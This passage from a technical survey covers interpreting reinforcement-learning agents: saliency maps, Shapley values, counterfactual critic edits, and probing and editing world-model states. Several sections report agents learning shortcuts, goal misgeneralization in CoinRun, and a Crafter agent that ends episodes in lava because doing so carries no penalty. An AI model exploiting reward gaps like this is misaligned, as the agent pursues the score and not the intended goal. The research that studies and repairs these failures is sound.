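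The second came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure. This suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Changing the displayed score did reduce the agent's reward, by an amount that depended on the type of change. But the score's saliency was almost the same for every type of change, so the saliency map did not show which changes would reduce the reward most.

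The third claim was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. Atrey and colleagues formed this impression themselves from watching the maps. When they moved the enemies closer or farther away, the effect on saliency was close to zero.

These results weaken the claims based on the saliency maps more than the maps themselves. An agent may respond to a tunnel on only one side of the screen, in which case a map that changes with the tunnel's position would be faithful. The Amidar agent did depend on the score, as its map suggested. But the maps could not show how the agent used the regions they highlighted. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring ideas but cannot establish explanations.

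Later work has mostly supported that conclusion. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tested whether a map depends on the network's learned weights and whether the pixels it ranks highest influence the decision. A map can pass both tests and still mislead. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height. Maps don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. To expose such shortcuts, they edit the game's memory, for instance so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored much worse on modified versions,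 most of which were meant to be easier or no harder for people.

CoinRun has a similar problem, because the coin always lies beside a wall at the end of the level. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. A network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall, and the values in normal play would be the same. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two features by comparing their own agent's critic output for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

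They also found that the actor and the critic had learned different things. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it in all 114 cases. Someone relying on a perfect explanation of the critic would therefore have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

Saliency maps are more convincing when researchers compare them across agents and then test the differences. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects instead of inspecting single frames. In Breakout, the bricks accounted for about 60 per cent of total saliency in DQN agents and a variant called QR-DQN, and about 20 per cent in two actor-critic types, A2C and PPO. The researchers used the maps to choose what to recolour. When they recoloured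 the bricks, the DQN-type agents lost nearly all their reward at points in training, which shows that these agents depend on the bricks' appearance. The actor-critic agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

### Sharing a value among features

A heat map has no natural unit. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, give each feature a share in the same unit as the value. To compute them, reveal the features one at a time, record how much the result changes as each one becomes known, and average over every possible order. For n features, the share of feature i is

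φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C with i added) − v(C)], summed over all sets C that leave out i,

where v(C) is the result when only the features in C are known. The shares add up to the difference between knowing every feature and knowing none. Features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and a feature that never changes the result gets zero. Together with a rule for combining games, these conditions single out the Shapley values.

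Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, call their version for agents SVERL. They insist on asking first what the shares are supposed to explain: the agent's behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, or a prediction of the outcome. In their example, a vehicle follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. It receives −1 per move and +10 on arrival, with no discounting. The sign at the first junction reads "right, 10 miles" and the sign at the second reads "left, 2 miles". Left and right at the first junction lead to equally long routes, so the return from there is 8 either way. From the second junction it is 9. At the first junction, the three explanations are:

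| What the shares explain | Both features known | Neither known | Share of direction | Share of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of turning right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Outcome: return actually obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The sign determines which way the vehicle turns, makes no difference to the return, and lowers the estimate because it reveals that the vehicle is still far away. Only the prediction row explains a critic, and it does not explain why the vehicle turns right. It is easy to misread as the reason for the turn because several earlier studies computed Shapley values for value functions alone. The difference is starker in noughts and crosses, where every game between perfect players is a draw, so the predicted return is always zero and no square has any share in it. Yet the opponent's two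 marks in a row clearly matter to what the agent should do, and the outcome shares show this.

The shares in the table also depend on what "unknown" means. The vehicle ignores distance, but distance gets half the credit for its behaviour because Beechey and colleagues replace an unknown feature by averaging over the visited states that match the known features. Among visited states, "10 miles" always goes with "right", so the distance alone is enough to infer the turn. One alternative is to fill in the missing feature with values from any visited state. An unused feature then gets a share of zero, but the calculation includes signs that don't exist, such as "right, 2 miles", and a network's output for an impossible input is hard to interpret. Beechey and colleagues prefer the first method. Its shares show which features are informative about the value, and these may not be the features that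 the network uses.

Even with that settled, a share can conceal how features work together. In the game Crafter, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to mine a diamond. Suppose that a critic gives these values, and treat a missing object as the "unknown" case:

| | No pickaxe | Pickaxe |
|---|---|---|
| No diamond | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Diamond | 2.0 | 2.9 |

There are two orders in which to add the objects, so

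- the diamond's share is ½ × [(2.0 − 2.0) + (2.9 − 1.8)] = 0.55;
- the pickaxe's share is ½ × [(1.8 − 2.0) + (2.9 − 2.0)] = 0.35.

The shares correctly add up to 0.9, the difference between 2.9 and 2.0, but they don't show that the diamond's value depends on the pickaxe. The diamond is worth nothing without the pickaxe and 1.1 with it, and its share of 0.55 is the average of the two. A critic that added 0.55 for any diamond and 0.35 for any pickaxe would produce the same shares, although it would not reflect the rule at all. The analyst needs all four values to tell these critics apart.

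Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since n features have 2ⁿ subsets. A Minesweeper board with 16 squares has 65,536, and Beechey and colleagues describe it as near the limit for exact calculation. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train one network to estimate the result when some features are missing, and a second to output each feature's share directly. They prove that sufficiently flexible networks would recover the exact values if training reached the best possible solution. In practice, errors in either network become errors in the explanation.

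### Changing one feature at a time

Naderi, Akherati and Chen applied counterfactual edits to the critic of a Crafter agent in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (October 2026). Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials, makes tools, fights creatures, and must keep up its food, water and energy. It receives a reward of 1 the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses. It sees its inventory and the nearby part of the map, and has no memory.

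The agent learned with PPO. Naderi and colleagues froze it after 10 billion steps and recorded 10,000 new episodes. Its observations are lists of symbols, not pixels, so an edit can replace a diamond with stone and leave everything else exactly as it was. This avoids the blurred or masked images that many saliency methods rely on. The procedure is short:

1. Select recorded states with a property of interest, such as a diamond within reach.
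2. Make edited versions of each state.
3. Use knowledge of the game to write down how the values of these versions should rank. This is the expected ordering.
4. Run the critic on every version, and count a success only if all the required inequalities hold.
5. Divide the successes by the number of states.

For the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues took the state just before the agent mined its first diamond in an episode, and made versions with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. They left out states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe, because the critic's estimate might then include the value of making one. The iron test has the same design with a stone pickaxe. The plant test replaces a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, with an unripe one. For the inventory test, they took observations from 20 and 80 per cent of the way through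 each episode and swapped their inventories. The last column gives the success rate that random values would produce.

| Test | Required ordering | Cases | Success rate | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | diamond with iron pickaxe above the other three versions | 3,483 | 95.6% | 25% |
| Iron | iron with stone pickaxe above the other three versions | 6,567 | 87.7% | 25% |
| Plant | ripe above unripe | 1,883 | 99.3% | 50% |
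| Inventory swap | late inventory below early inventory, in both observations | 10,000 | 89.1% | 25% |
| Water | water adds most value when health and drink are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% | about 23% |
| Food | a cow adds most value when health and food are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% | about 23% |

All six rates are far above chance, and with so many cases the statistical uncertainty is under one percentage point. But they all come from one trained agent, so another training run might give different figures.

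Random values are also an easy opponent to beat. A critic that added a fixed bonus for any diamond and another for any pickaxe would pass the diamond test every time, since the version with both would always come out on top. A better test of the rule is whether the diamond adds more value *with* the pickaxe than without it:

V(diamond, pickaxe) − V(no diamond, pickaxe) > V(diamond, no pickaxe) − V(no diamond, no pickaxe).

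In the worked example, this compares 1.1 with 0. For a critic that only adds bonuses, the two sides are equal and the test fails. The water and food tests have this form because they compare how much the resource adds under different conditions. Visible water added more value at a drink level of 0 than at 9 in 98.5 per cent of low-health states, and for cows and food the figure was 99.8 per cent. The water and food tests are therefore better evidence than the diamond test that the critic combines features, even though their overall success rates are lower.

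Another weakness of the diamond, iron and plant tests is that the unedited state should always rank highest. A critic that gave lower values to anything unfamiliar would therefore pass, even if its values reflected none of the game's rules. One remedy is to include edits that should raise the value, such as ripening an unripe plant. The inventory swap already does this, since giving an early inventory to a late observation has to increase its value.

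The 95.6 per cent success rate covers only diamonds that the agent was about to mine, because every diamond state comes from just before a successful collection. The agent collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of episodes. If the critic fails to detect some diamonds and the agent walks past them, the test excludes those states.

A failed ordering doesn't prove that the agent is missing a rule. Mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, and this agent collected stone in practically every episode. Yet its critic usually gives a lower value to a state with stone and a wood pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the strong influence of the inventory. The critic may even be right, because an agent with no pickaxe can probably still earn the reward for making one, and an expert thinking only of the mining rule can easily overlook that and get the ordering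 wrong.

### From low values to lava

Naderi and colleagues ran the inventory test to explain why the critic's value starts high in each episode, falls quickly and then stays near zero, even though the agent has no memory of what it has achieved. They suspected that the value depends on the inventory because its contents indicate progress. For example, a stone pickaxe in the inventory means that the agent has already collected the reward for making one. Adding tools and materials to an empty inventory generally lowered the value, and the swap confirmed the pattern across episodes.

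The low values may explain why the agent ended 69.0 per cent of episodes by walking into lava. The share was 78.0 per cent in episodes where it had collected a diamond and 64.2 per cent in the others. Walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, whereas an agent dying slowly of hunger or thirst loses 0.1 in reward for every point of health. Regaining health doesn't fully make up for losing it, because later rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.99, losing a point of health now and regaining it ten steps later is worth −0.1 + 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about −0.01. Once few achievements remain within reach, ending the episode can therefore yield a higher return than carrying on.

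The states just before the agent entered the lava fit this account. The critic's value was negative in 71.8 per cent of them, and food, water or energy was at 2 or below (out of 9) in 99.2 per cent. Naderi and colleagues then trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death, including death in lava. This agent no longer ended its episodes by entering lava, and it became much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant.

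This is a good example of an explanation that leads to a repair, but parts of it remain uncertain. The percentages would be more informative alongside the same figures for states in which the agent stood beside lava and walked away. The penalty would also reduce careless deaths, since an agent that loses nothing by touching lava has little reason to learn to avoid it. The critic doesn't choose the actions, so a more direct test would raise the food and water levels in states at the edge of the lava and check whether the policy becomes less likely to step in.

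### Does the critic contain a world model?

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic has an implicit world model. They argue that if it had learned only correlations with reward, its value estimate would rise at the sight of a diamond whether or not the agent had a pickaxe. But having both a diamond in sight and a pickaxe also correlates with reward. A critic could be just a table of average returns, with one row for each of the four cases (diamond in sight or not, pickaxe or not). The row with both would have the highest average, because a reward of 1 usually follows soon after. This table would pass the diamond test and the stricter test of interaction, but it would not be a world model in the sense of a predictor, because it doesn't record which state follows an action.

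The edits show that the critic's output depends on the right features, often in the right combination. An auditor needs this information to find out whether a critic overrates or ignores something. But because of value equivalence, the edits don't show which transition model, if any, the values are based on. The critic's hidden layers might contain predictions of future states, but finding them would require probing or editing activations instead of editing the input.

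Some edited states may also be rare or impossible in play. An edit can place an inventory from late in the game in surroundings where no agent would yet have those tools, and the critic has had little or no training on such cases. Its output there still shows how the network responds, but may not reflect the values that guided learning. Naderi and colleagues recorded more than 9.4 million steps, so an analyst could look for real states that resemble each edited version and check whether the critic ranks them the same way.

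## Reading and editing the internal state of a learned world model

An analyst who studies an explicit world model knows where to look, but the model's internal state is a list of hundreds or thousands of unlabelled numbers. Probes and interventions are the main tools for interpreting them. In 2026 researchers made the tests for interventions much stricter, and several kinds of edit that pass the easier tests fail the stricter ones.

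### The probing procedure

A probing study has five steps:

1. Choose a quantity whose true value is known at every time step, such as the position of the ball in Breakout. In Atari games, researchers can read it from the game's memory.
2. Run the world model on recorded frames and save the activations of each layer.
3. Train a linear probe, which predicts the quantity from a weighted sum of the activations, and a nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network.
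4. Measure both probes on data held back from their training.
5. Repeat the measurement with raw input in place of the activations, with the activations of an untrained network, and with the true values in shuffled order.

The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's mean squared error to the variance of the quantity it predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

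Probing the raw input shows whether the quantity was already easy to read before the model processed it. Probing the untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture alone. Shuffled values leave the probe nothing to learn, so a high score on them means that the procedure is faulty. The nonlinear probe helps show how the model stores the quantity. If it scores much higher than the linear one, either the information is present but not as a simple direction in the activations, or the probe is doing some of the computation itself.

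Small choices in how a probe is trained and tested can change the result. Neighbouring frames of a game are nearly identical, so a probe can score well through memorization if it is tested on frames from an episode used in training. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026), which probes models of simple control tasks such as balancing a pole, therefore tests its probes only on episodes not used in training. It also trains separate probes for the cosine and sine of each angle, so that 359° and 1° are not treated as far apart.

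### Ball and paddle in Breakout

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied the procedure to two world models of Atari games. IRIS has a tokeniser that turns each frame into 16 tokens and a transformer that predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image, using a network that narrows to a bottleneck in the middle. Zhang recorded 10,000 frames per game. In Breakout, the best layer of each model gave these R² scores:

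| Probe reads from | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled values | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
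| DIAMOND, nonlinear | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A linear probe reads the paddle's position from raw pixels as well as it does from the activations, so the near-perfect probe scores for the paddle give no evidence that the model did more than pass its input along. The same is true of the score display. The ball scores do give such evidence, because a linear probe can read the ball's position from both models' activations but not from raw pixels or the untrained network.

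Raw pixels contain the ball's position, since people play by looking at the screen. The score of −1.31 means only that a linear probe failed to extract it. If the probe read full-colour frames of 64 by 64 pixels, it had 12,288 inputs and only about 8,000 training frames, so overfitting could explain much of the failure. The untrained network is also a suspiciously weak control, since it scores −1.14 even for the paddle, which is visible in its input.

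Comparing layers shows which part of the model makes the ball's position readable. In IRIS, the tokeniser's output already gives an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raises this by only 0.02. Most of the readable information about the ball's position is therefore present before the transformer, which predicts the future. In DIAMOND, the linear score peaks at the bottleneck. In one later layer it falls to −0.27 while the nonlinear probe still reaches 0.91, which means the layer keeps the ball's position in a form that a linear probe misses. Both models score higher in Pong, with linear scores of 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball, perhaps because Pong has no bricks.

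None of these probes tested for the ball's velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball will go, so they are evidence of a state representation rather than of a predictor.

### Low scores in the wrong place and high scores for poor predictors

An analyst can get a low score by probing the wrong part of a model, even when the information is present elsewhere in it. DreamerV3 turns each observation into a probability distribution over codes and then draws one code at random. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) tried to read a task variable from six parts of DreamerV3's state at four stages of training. Only the distribution passed at every stage. The sampled code, the most likely code and the recurrent summary of the past failed at every stage, and drawing up to 1,024 samples did not raise the sampled code's result to the distribution's level.

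A probe can also score well on a model that predicts poorly. Vakalis tested three copies of LeWorldModel, a world model trained only to predict video, on a simulated running robot called Cheetah. A probe read the relevant quantity from the models' states with an R² of about 0.6. But when the models predicted how different motor commands would change the robot's speed after five steps, their R² for the effect was between −6.33 and −3.36. Predicting no effect would have been much more accurate. Even from real outcomes, the probe recovered these effects with an R² of only 0.13 to 0.20, but that is still far above the R² of the models' predictions. Other tests gave less extreme results. Five models of another type predicted effects close to zero, and on a second task only one of three LeWorldModel copies did worse than predicting no effect.

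Probe scores are also poor guides to how useful a model is for planning. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compares several versions of a world model on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Four versions had almost the same probe score for the state (an R² of 0.89 or 0.90), but their planning success ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

### Shifting activations along a probe direction

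To find out whether a model uses what a probe reads, Zhang changed the activations in the middle of IRIS. A linear probe's weights define a direction ŵ along which the probe's reading rises fastest. The test moves the activations h along it,

h′ = h + αŵ,

and measures how much the model's predictions change, using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The change grew with the size of the shift α, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball's horizontal position, the ball's vertical position and the paddle. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations.

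That conclusion is too strong, because a larger shift in almost any direction changes the predictions more. For small shifts, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of α whenever the direction has any effect. If α takes evenly spaced values from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same figure, and the paper reports no comparison with one. Any change in the predictions also counts as a success, so a shift towards "ball further right" would pass even if it only made the predicted bricks flicker.

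The effect sizes are more informative than the correlations. At the largest shift, moving along the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as moving along a ball direction (0.033 against 0.002). Both effects are small compared with those of a cruder test, in which Zhang replaced one of the 16 tokens. Replacing the token that covers the score and part of the bricks produced a divergence above 1 and changed about half of the predicted tokens.

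Studies of language models show why the effect of an edit should be compared with the effects of control edits. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a probe could read from an agent's activations how settled its choice of action was. Yet adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in only 3.6 per cent of cases, exactly as often as adding a random direction of the same size. A convincing test needs edits aimed at the wrong target as well as random ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) found that in one model the intended direction had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction and 0.67 for one made for a different task.

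### An edit that has to start the right future

Liu and Chen (2026) set a much harder test in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*. They edited a model's state once and required its predictions to follow the intended course for the next 12 steps, without further corrections or new observations.

The researchers' world is a square arena in which two discs move, bounce off the walls and collide. The model's recurrent state has 192 numbers. The researchers try to change one disc's horizontal or vertical velocity inside that state. Because the simulator is exact, they can compute what should happen afterwards.

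They first showed the model the changed velocity as an ordinary observation and confirmed that its rollout then matched the simulator. Without this check, a failed edit could be the fault of the model instead of the edit. They then recorded, in 1,024 cases, how the hidden state differed with and without the changed observation, and found the few directions that best account for these differences. Finally, they fitted a linear regression that takes the discs' current positions and velocities and the requested change, and predicts how far to move along each direction. The edit is

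z* = z + U₄c,

where z is the original state, U₄ contains four directions and c contains the four predicted amounts. The regression never sees the hidden state that the changed observation would have produced, so the edit is a real prediction and not a copy of the answer.

A test case passes only if five errors all stay within set limits. They cover the edited velocity, quantities that follow from it such as relative speed, the 12-step trajectory, everything that should have stayed the same, and consistency with the simulator's laws of motion. One or two directions were not enough, and four was the smallest number that worked, though three was not tested.

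Liu and Chen then fixed every setting and trained three new models. A model had to pass at least 80 per cent of cases both in runs without collisions and in runs where the edit affected what happened around a collision:

| New model | Cases passed, no collision | Cases passed, collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87% | 91% | pass |
| Second | 100% | 92% | pass |
| Third | 71% | 97% | fail |

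The researchers had set the standard in advance at two passes out of three. Random edits of the same size passed in none of the three models, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also failed to reproduce the intended future. The four directions also worked for requested changes that were not in the data used to fit the regression. When the researchers changed both velocity components of a disc at once, the median pass rate across three models was 90 per cent.

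A failed experiment in the same paper shows why these controls matter. The researchers also tried to edit a disc's position, and the edited rollouts passed the basic accuracy test in all three development models. But rollouts with no edit and rollouts with a random edit also passed. The requested shifts were at most 0.2 units in an arena where a disc's centre can move across 9.5 units, so an unedited rollout was already close enough to the target to pass. Without these controls, the result would have looked like a discovery about how the model stores position.

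### Following the edit through the model

It is tempting to conclude that the model keeps velocity in four of its dimensions. The same two researchers tested this in a follow-up, and found that the edit leaves those dimensions almost at once. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Compact but Moving*, tracked the difference δ between the edited and unedited states as the model ran on. If the edit is small, this difference after k steps is approximately

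δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀δ₀,

where each J is the matrix of derivatives of the model's next state with respect to its present state, taken along the unedited rollout. Multiplying the four original directions by the same matrices gives four new directions in which the edit should now lie.

After one step, only 1 to 14 per cent of the edit (measured by squared length) remained in the original four directions, while 87 to 97 per cent lay in the new ones. The figures were similar after 12 steps. An analyst who checked only the original directions would have concluded that the edit had nearly vanished, although it was still steering the rollout. New edits along the original directions work at neighbouring time steps, so those directions are better understood as a way to edit the model's state than as the place where it stores velocity.

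Chen and Liu also tested whether the moved edit still worked. They took the unedited state at a later step, added the difference predicted by the formula, and let the model continue. Across nine models, this recovered between 74 and 103 per cent of the original edit's improvement. To pass in full, a model also had to do better with this correction than with three control corrections, one of opposite sign, one for the wrong disc and one in an unrelated direction. Seven of ten models passed. One had failed a basic check of its predictions before the test began, and the other two failed the control comparisons or had too few usable cases.

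These are the most carefully controlled edits of a world model so far, but the setting is very simple. The model received positions and velocities with a little noise added instead of images, half of its training sequences contained the kind of velocity change it was later tested on, and every action was zero. There was no agent, so the experiments did not test whether editing a world model would change an agent's decisions.

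### Edits in DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM

*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar standard to image-based world models. The researchers edited DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and the transformer-based STORM on Crafter, CoinRun and Cartpole. Each edit changes the model's activations during one prediction. The model then continues on its own, alongside an unedited copy with the same actions and random noise. The researchers measured how much the edit improved that prediction and, on average, the next eight.

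They first tested whether a useful edit was possible at all, using a reference edit that replaces the activations with those the model computes from the real observation. This edit requires the right answer in advance, so it can serve only as a benchmark. They then compared it with ten methods that derive the edit from training examples. The figures below are percentage points of improvement over the unedited copy, and are comparable only within a task. The last column shows the result for whichever of the ten methods did best on the test data, which overstates their performance.

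| Model and task | Reference edit, at once | Reference edit, next 8 steps | Best of ten methods, next 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.2 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 6.0 | 9.0 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.3 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
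| STORM, Cartpole | 12.1 | 8.9 | 0.7 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.2 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

The reference edit helped in all nine cases, so corrections at these points in the models can last. The other methods mostly achieved little, and many of their small gains are indistinguishable from zero. Two of the ten push the activations along probe directions, as in Zhang's test, and their probes read the same features used to score the edits. These two methods produced a few of the better results but also some harmful ones. Being able to read a quantity from a model's state evidently does not give an analyst a reliable way to change it.

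A fitted edit can fail because it is too small or because it points in the wrong direction. Yao and colleagues distinguished these causes by shrinking the reference edit to the size of the failed fitted edit. In DIAMOND on Crafter, the shrunken reference edit also did little, so the fitted edit failed mainly because it was too small. In DreamerV3 on Crafter, the shrunken reference edit still helped while the fitted edit did harm, so the fitted edit pointed in the wrong direction. Scarce data probably contributed, since the methods learned from only 15 to 36 examples per task. In 68 of 90 combinations of method, model and task, the gain was smaller on new test data than on the data used to choose the settings, and in 25 an apparent improvement turned into harm.

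The researchers tested which components carry an edit forward by letting the edit take effect, resetting one component to its unedited value at the next step, and measuring how much of the effect survived. In DIAMOND, resetting the newest generated frame removed most of the effect. In DreamerV3, the effect survived a reset of the sampled code but disappeared after a reset of the recurrent summary. In STORM, both the current code and the memory of earlier steps carried the effect. The recurrent summary is also one of the parts of DreamerV3 from which Vakalis could not read the task variable. The tasks and quantities differ, but together the results suggest that the best place to read information may not be the place that carries it to later steps.

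Most editing methods learn to fix the current prediction, although the goal is to fix later ones. Yao and colleagues retrained one of these methods to reduce the error over the following four steps. The retrained version beat the original in three of nine cases at the moment of the edit, in five over the next eight steps, and in six over steps 17 to 24. Retraining helped most clearly with DIAMOND on Cartpole, where it raised the eight-step gain from 0.3 to 3.2 points, but with DIAMOND on CoinRun it made the edited prediction 8.7 points worse.

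### World models built to be readable

Designers can build structure into a world model instead of searching for it in a finished one. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large pretrained world model that predicts video for many tasks. The researchers keep its tokeniser unchanged and train four small networks to re-encode each frame's code into four equal-sized groups of numbers, according to whether the content responds to the agent's actions and whether it matters for reward. Only the two "controllable" groups receive the action as input, and a reward predictor uses only the two "reward-relevant" groups. The four groups together must reconstruct the original code, so that no information is lost. The researchers then fine-tune the dynamics model to predict the new codes.

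To test the split, they played the same episodes twice with different backgrounds, keeping the actions, object positions and rewards identical. Ideally, changing the background would affect only the two reward-irrelevant groups. Together, these groups received 79 per cent of the change in one task and 74 per cent in another, compared with 44 and 46 per cent for the corresponding half of the original code. The split is therefore useful, but a fifth to a quarter of an irrelevant change still reaches the groups labelled as relevant.

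The researchers also used the model for planning, with scores scaled so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1:

| Tasks | Original model | Original model with equal extra training | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks from training | 0.175 | 0.167 | 0.199 |
| 6 altered versions of these | 0.246 | not reported | 0.307 |
| 4 new environments | 0.028 | not reported | −0.055 |

So readability did not reduce performance on familiar tasks and may have improved it, though the evidence for an improvement is weak. One task, turning a simulated object with a finger, accounts for about 70 per cent of the net gain on the training tasks, and Jha and colleagues report no significance tests. Among the altered tasks, CausalDreamer did better when the background or the object changed and worse in all three mazes with a new layout. In new environments, neither model was meaningfully better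 than acting at random.

The training also does not guarantee that the groups match their labels. The "uncontrollable" groups do not receive the action, but they are computed from the whole frame, which already shows the action's effects. Nothing penalises reward information in the "irrelevant" groups. When the fine-tuned dynamics model predicts the next code, all four groups have access to the action, and its own reward predictor uses all four. Jha and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and say that they did not test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions or whether reward-relevant content stays in its own groups.

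An analyst could test both labels, reward-relevant and controllable, with small changes to the background experiment. Moving the target object should change mainly the reward-relevant groups, and replaying a scene with a different action should change mainly the controllable ones. A stricter test would copy the two irrelevant groups from one background to the other and let the model continue predicting. If the labels are right, the background in the predicted video should change and stay changed, while the predicted rewards stay the same.

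## Finding plans and dynamics inside an agent trained without a world model

A model-free agent has no separate world model to probe or edit, so anything it has learned about how its environment works is in the network that chooses its actions. Researchers have searched for this knowledge most thoroughly in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around an 8 by 8 grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, and receives 10 for finishing the level. It also receives a small penalty for every step.

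The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an actor-critic design that Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. A channel is one of these 32 numbers across all the squares, and it works as a map of the board. Small grids of weights, called kernels, update each square's numbers from those at that square and its eight neighbours, so information mostly spreads one square at a time. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

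Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, start from two signs that DRC agents plan. These agents do better at Sokoban than MuZero, which has an explicit model, and they solve more levels when made to stand still for the first few steps, which gives them extra ticks of computation. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their agent paces in cycles at the start of a level to gain computation, and that training encourages this. But behaviour alone doesn't show that these agents plan, because a large collection of rules of thumb might also work better with more ticks.

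Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They test for this by probing for the parts of a plan, watching the plan develop, and then changing it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

### Probing for future moves

Their agent solved 97.3 per cent of new levels after 250 million training steps. They guessed that it plans square by square, and defined two quantities for each square:

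- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or "never";
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, or "never".

Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill in the true answers only after each episode ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the answers from the network's memory at the matching square, and trained the same kind of probe on the observation for comparison.

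Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe could be right most of the time by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines how many of a probe's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds. Averaged over the five possible answers, the scores were:

| Probe reads from | Agent's direction | Box's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Observation, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
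| Observation, 3 by 3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Last layer's memory, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Last layer's memory, 3 by 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The one-square observation is an easy baseline to beat, because it shows only what the square contains, such as a wall or a box. Stronger evidence comes from adding the neighbouring squares, which doubles the score for the observation but raises it only slightly for the memory. This suggests that the network stores the future move at the square where it will happen.

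An untrained DRC would have been a stricter control, since its kernels also carry information in from other squares. Bush and colleagues probed the network at many points during training and found that the plan became readable early, in the same period that the agent began to benefit from extra ticks. But many things improve early in training, so this correlation is weak evidence that the benefit comes from the plan.

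### Watching the plan form

The probes' outputs for the whole board can be drawn as arrows, which usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When the arrows are redrawn after every tick, some routes grow forward from a box and others grow backward from a target, and several can grow at once. In one level, the first route drawn led a box down a short corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent from reaching another box and target. Over the following ticks, a longer route replaced it.

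Pictures like these are selected examples, but two broader tests support them. In one, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour increasingly well over those ticks.

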